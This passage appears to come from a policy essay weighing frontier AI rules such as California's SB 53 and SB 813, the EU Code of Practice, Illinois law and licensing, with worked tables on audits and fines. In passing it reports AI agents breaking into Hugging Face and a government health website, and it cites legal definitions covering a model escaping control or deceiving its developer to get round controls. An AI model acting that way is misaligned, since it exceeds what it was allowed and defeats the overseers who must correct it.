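| Version | Alder's average gain (millions) | Birch's average gain (millions) | Who gets an audit |
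|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defence | 30 | 10 | Both |
| Rebuttable presumption | 6 | −2 | Alder only |
| Enacted law | −6 | −8 | Neither |

The full defence attracts Birch because Birch has the most liability to escape, as the dirtier company did in the Responsible Care example. It would also leave victims uncompensated whenever Birch passed by luck. The enacted law avoids both problems, but its reward may be too small to attract even a committed developer. The middle version separates the two developers only because of the percentages chosen here, and legislators could not have known the real percentages.

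The enacted wording may help because it makes the fact of an audit relevant, and a court that hears about an audit will probably want to know what the auditor found. A bad report could then help the victims. Birch is more likely than Alder to get a bad report, so it has more to fear from an audit.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill even after legislators clarified that audits were voluntary. It argued that mentioning audits in lawsuits would push companies to get audited to protect themselves. It asked for a guarantee that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish a developer's fault. The law provides only that failing to comply with a standard does not by itself establish liability.

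If the association is right, SB 813 could become a stronger screen than its text suggests. Once most developers have audits, a jury may wonder why Birch has none. That would put pressure on Birch to get one, but a small company that couldn't afford an audit would face the same suspicion.

Legislators also removed a second way for developers to distinguish themselves. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and one to identify systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. A developer could have chosen the harder standard as a signal. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both sets.

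### The European code as a menu

The AI Act gives developers a choice that resembles the menus in the screening models. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer can sign the Code and use it to show compliance with the Act, or refuse and show compliance another way.

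Signatories get more legal certainty and less paperwork, and the Commission can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Developers that do not sign have the same legal duties but must explain how their own measures meet them, and the Commission has warned that these developers may receive more requests for information.

In return, signatories to the safety chapter accept detailed procedures. They must normally bring in outside evaluators for their most powerful models, and promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria for that judgement, so signing does not commit Birch to the limits Alder would choose.

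When the Commission published the first list of signatories in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta had refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

These choices don't match the companies' safety records very well. A regulator that took a signature on the safety chapter as a sign of commitment would have trusted xAI more than Meta, but the Future of Life Institute's panel later graded Meta's safety framework above xAI's. Mistral signed the whole Code but had published no framework when the panel graded it. Mistral may still have complied with the Code, which requires developers to send frameworks to the regulator but not always to publish them in full.

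Legal strategy explains the pattern at least as well. A company that expects lawsuits over its training data has a reason to avoid the copyright chapter, even if it is cautious about dangerous models. Meta's refusal is slightly more informative, because Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. But a company may refuse because its lawyers prefer to argue about the Act itself.

The menu would sort developers better if an uncommitted developer had more to lose than a committed one by choosing the easier treatment. For instance, if signing gave evaluators the right to report a suppressed test result directly to the Commission, Birch would risk more by signing than Alder would.

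### Fines compared with revenue

SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, which could make a published promise expensive to break, but the maximum penalty per violation is small relative to the developer's revenue. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) gives the maximum as 1 million dollars. A company counts as large if its revenue is more than 500 million dollars a year, and at that level it earns 1 million in about 18 hours. A company with revenue of 20 billion earns 1 million in less than half an hour.

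As in the earlier tying-hands example, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain to deter a violation. Suppose a developer gains 2 percent of its yearly revenue by breaking its framework. That is 10 million dollars for the smaller company and 400 million for the larger one. The table gives the detection rate at which each would break even.

| Maximum fine | Detection rate needed with revenue of $500 million | Detection rate needed with revenue of $20 billion |
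|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53) | Impossible | Impossible |
| $3 million (repeat violations in New York and Illinois) | Impossible | Impossible |
| $10 million (an earlier version of SB 53) | 100% | Impossible |
| 3% of revenue (EU AI Act) | 67% | 67% |

SB 53's penalty would not deter either company, even if it were certain to be caught. To deter them, the state would have to find more than ten violations by the smaller company, or 400 by the larger. A single breach might count as several violations, since the penalty also covers false statements, missing documents and unreported incidents, but probably not that many. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The original maximum would have barely deterred the smaller company and made little difference to the larger one.

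A fine set as a percentage of revenue deters both companies equally well because it grows with what they gain from a breach. It may still be too low if the regulator finds only one breach in five, which could happen when the developer holds the evidence. The maximum fine would then have to exceed 10 percent of revenue.

The small fine is better suited to enforcing paperwork requirements. If Birch could save 200,000 dollars by not publishing a required report, a fine of 1 million dollars would deter it as long as the state noticed more than one missing report in five, and missing reports are easy to notice. SB 53 can therefore make developers publish their frameworks, but it gives them much less reason to follow those frameworks when a valuable release is at stake.

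Lawsuits and lost customers could cost a developer far more than the fine, but only if someone has suffered harm that a court will compensate or customers care about the breach. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, so a customer or competitor cannot sue under it.

### Who falls below the threshold

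California, New York and Illinois all reserve their main duties for developers with more than 500 million dollars in revenue, because compliance costs would take a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. For example, a 2 million dollar audit would take 0.4 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold and 20 percent for one with 10 million dollars in revenue.

Revenue is a better guide to what a company can afford than to the danger it poses. A new laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before selling anything. In Illinois, it would have to publish a short report on the model and report serious incidents, but would need neither a safety framework nor an auditor. A company that can buy 10²⁶ operations of computing can probably afford an audit, whatever its sales.

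The Illinois law also takes effect slowly for growing companies, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If a company's revenue passes $500 million in February 2028, it does not become a large developer until January 2029, and its duty to hire an auditor begins 90 days later. It could release several models in the 14 months before that duty begins.

Below the threshold, a regulator cannot tell a small Alder from a small Birch. SB 813 may help, because an exempt company that pays for an audit does so voluntarily. But if only well-funded companies can afford to volunteer, the audits will partly reveal who has money. A state could instead require audits of everyone who trains a frontier model and subsidise the smallest. The subsidy would not weaken any sorting, since nobody could decline the audit.

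Guha and colleagues warn that registration criteria such as computing power and revenue may not track risk. A smaller model that specialises in biology could be more dangerous than a large general one. A regulator could add a test of abilities to the threshold, but it would then have to test models before knowing which ones needed testing.

### The case for licensing

A developer that fails to get a licence cannot release its model. The smallest developer that SB 53 classes as large would lose about $42 million in revenue for each month that a regulator kept all its models off the market, whereas the law's maximum fine is $1 million. Licensing also lets the regulator act before anyone is harmed, while courts award damages only afterwards.

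A licence would also set a common standard. Under the current state laws, a developer writes the framework it must follow, so a cautious company takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. With a licensing test, Birch could not avoid that risk by writing a weaker framework.

AI companies themselves have called for licensing. Guha and colleagues cite Sam Altman of OpenAI's testimony in May 2023 and a Microsoft proposal from the same month, but they are sceptical of licensing on several grounds.

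A rule may not address the harm that motivates it. Much of the early interest in licences followed a report that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had used chatbots for an hour to get information on causing a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. If a chatbot adds little to what anyone can read, controlling laboratories and suppliers of materials might reduce the danger more than licensing chatbots.

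That argument was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now, at least for hacking. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did the damage themselves, so the comparison with an encyclopaedia does not apply to them. For biological weapons, a licensing body would still need to measure how much a model adds to what other sources provide, and refuse a licence only if it adds a lot.

Another objection is that nobody has agreed on a standard. Guha and colleagues think it is difficult to define one that does not depend on how people will use the model, and a general-purpose model has countless uses. An advocate of licensing could reply that the test need only cover a few severe dangers, such as an agent attacking computers outside its permitted area. Such a test would be easier to administer, but a developer could pass it while neglecting every other danger.

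Guha and colleagues also doubt that government agencies could supervise and enforce a licensing system. An agency without enough experts might fail safe models and pass dangerous ones. If 30 percent of uncommitted developers passed its test and a licence was worth 1 billion dollars, the test would have to cost each of them more than 300 million dollars to deter them. New York's new evaluation centre partly addresses this problem. It will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the frameworks that developers submit, with 55 million dollars in funding, according to the trade publication The Paypers. But reviewing a framework is less demanding than deciding whether a company may sell its main product, and a wrong refusal could cost that company billions.

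The remaining objection is that licences protect incumbents. A licence that costs 20 million dollars to obtain would take 4 percent of yearly revenue from a company that earns 500 million and 0.1 percent from one that earns 20 billion. A large developer might ask for licences because they would hurt its rivals more than itself, as in Denicolò's model of overcompliance.

A regulator could limit the harm to competition by charging fees in proportion to revenue and helping small companies with the forms. An exemption like the 500 million dollar threshold would also protect small companies, but it would leave their models untested. There is some evidence that incumbents do not all welcome every rule they can afford. The Business Software Alliance opposed even a system of voluntary audits, and recommended that companies assess their own risks instead. However, a trade association does not speak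 for each member on every point, and OpenAI may prefer one national licence to fifty state systems.

Like any binding veto, a licence would protect the public without revealing which developers are committed to safety. It is most useful where any reliance on that commitment would be too risky.

### "Trust but verify" in practice

California chose a different approach, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how the state is carrying it out. SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues argue that acting too early could entrench bad rules while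 waiting could leave people exposed, so the law's first task is to produce evidence for later laws.

So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. SB 53 states that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). California has required developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, but it does not require outside audits. Its criteria for recognised auditors are due in 2028, and its ban on unregistered auditors begins in 2029. Singer and colleagues conclude that the state needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

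California also has to decide how detailed a framework must be. Precise limits are easier to enforce than vague ones, but developers will have a reason to set limits they expect to meet.

Incident reports could provide better evidence of commitment, because they show how a developer behaves when something has gone wrong. Singer and colleagues want California to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and the Illinois definitions show why this is hard. In Illinois, a model's escape from its developer's control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, such as a billion dollars in damage from one cyberattack. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls may also count. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so the law might not have required a report unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

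Australia's law may have a wider scope. On 10 November 2026, its government announced that it would legislate six duties for frontier AI companies, including rapid notification of incidents and independent evaluation. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the announcement coincided with the findings of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. The government has not said whether a poor evaluation result would block a release.

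It also has to decide how to treat companies that report their own failures. A parliamentary committee recommended limits on how enforcers could use information that a company volunteers about unauthorised activity, and the government has agreed to explore similar protection. If Alder is heavily fined after reporting a near miss that nobody else would have found, it ends up worse off than Birch, which stays silent and isn't fined. Full immunity would be too generous, because Birch could then escape a penalty by reporting a breach just before someone else exposed it. The American Audit Policy for polluters guarded against this with deadlines and exclusions.

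All these systems depend on a small number of experts. The Carnegie report notes that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another writer to the California Office of Emergency Services. Such moves spread knowledge and don't show that anyone's judgement was biased, but an auditor who hopes for a job at Birch has a reason to be lenient. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version of California's auditor law would have barred auditors from working for a company for a year after auditing it. The enacted version forbids them to seek or accept a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can start negotiating as soon as it is over.
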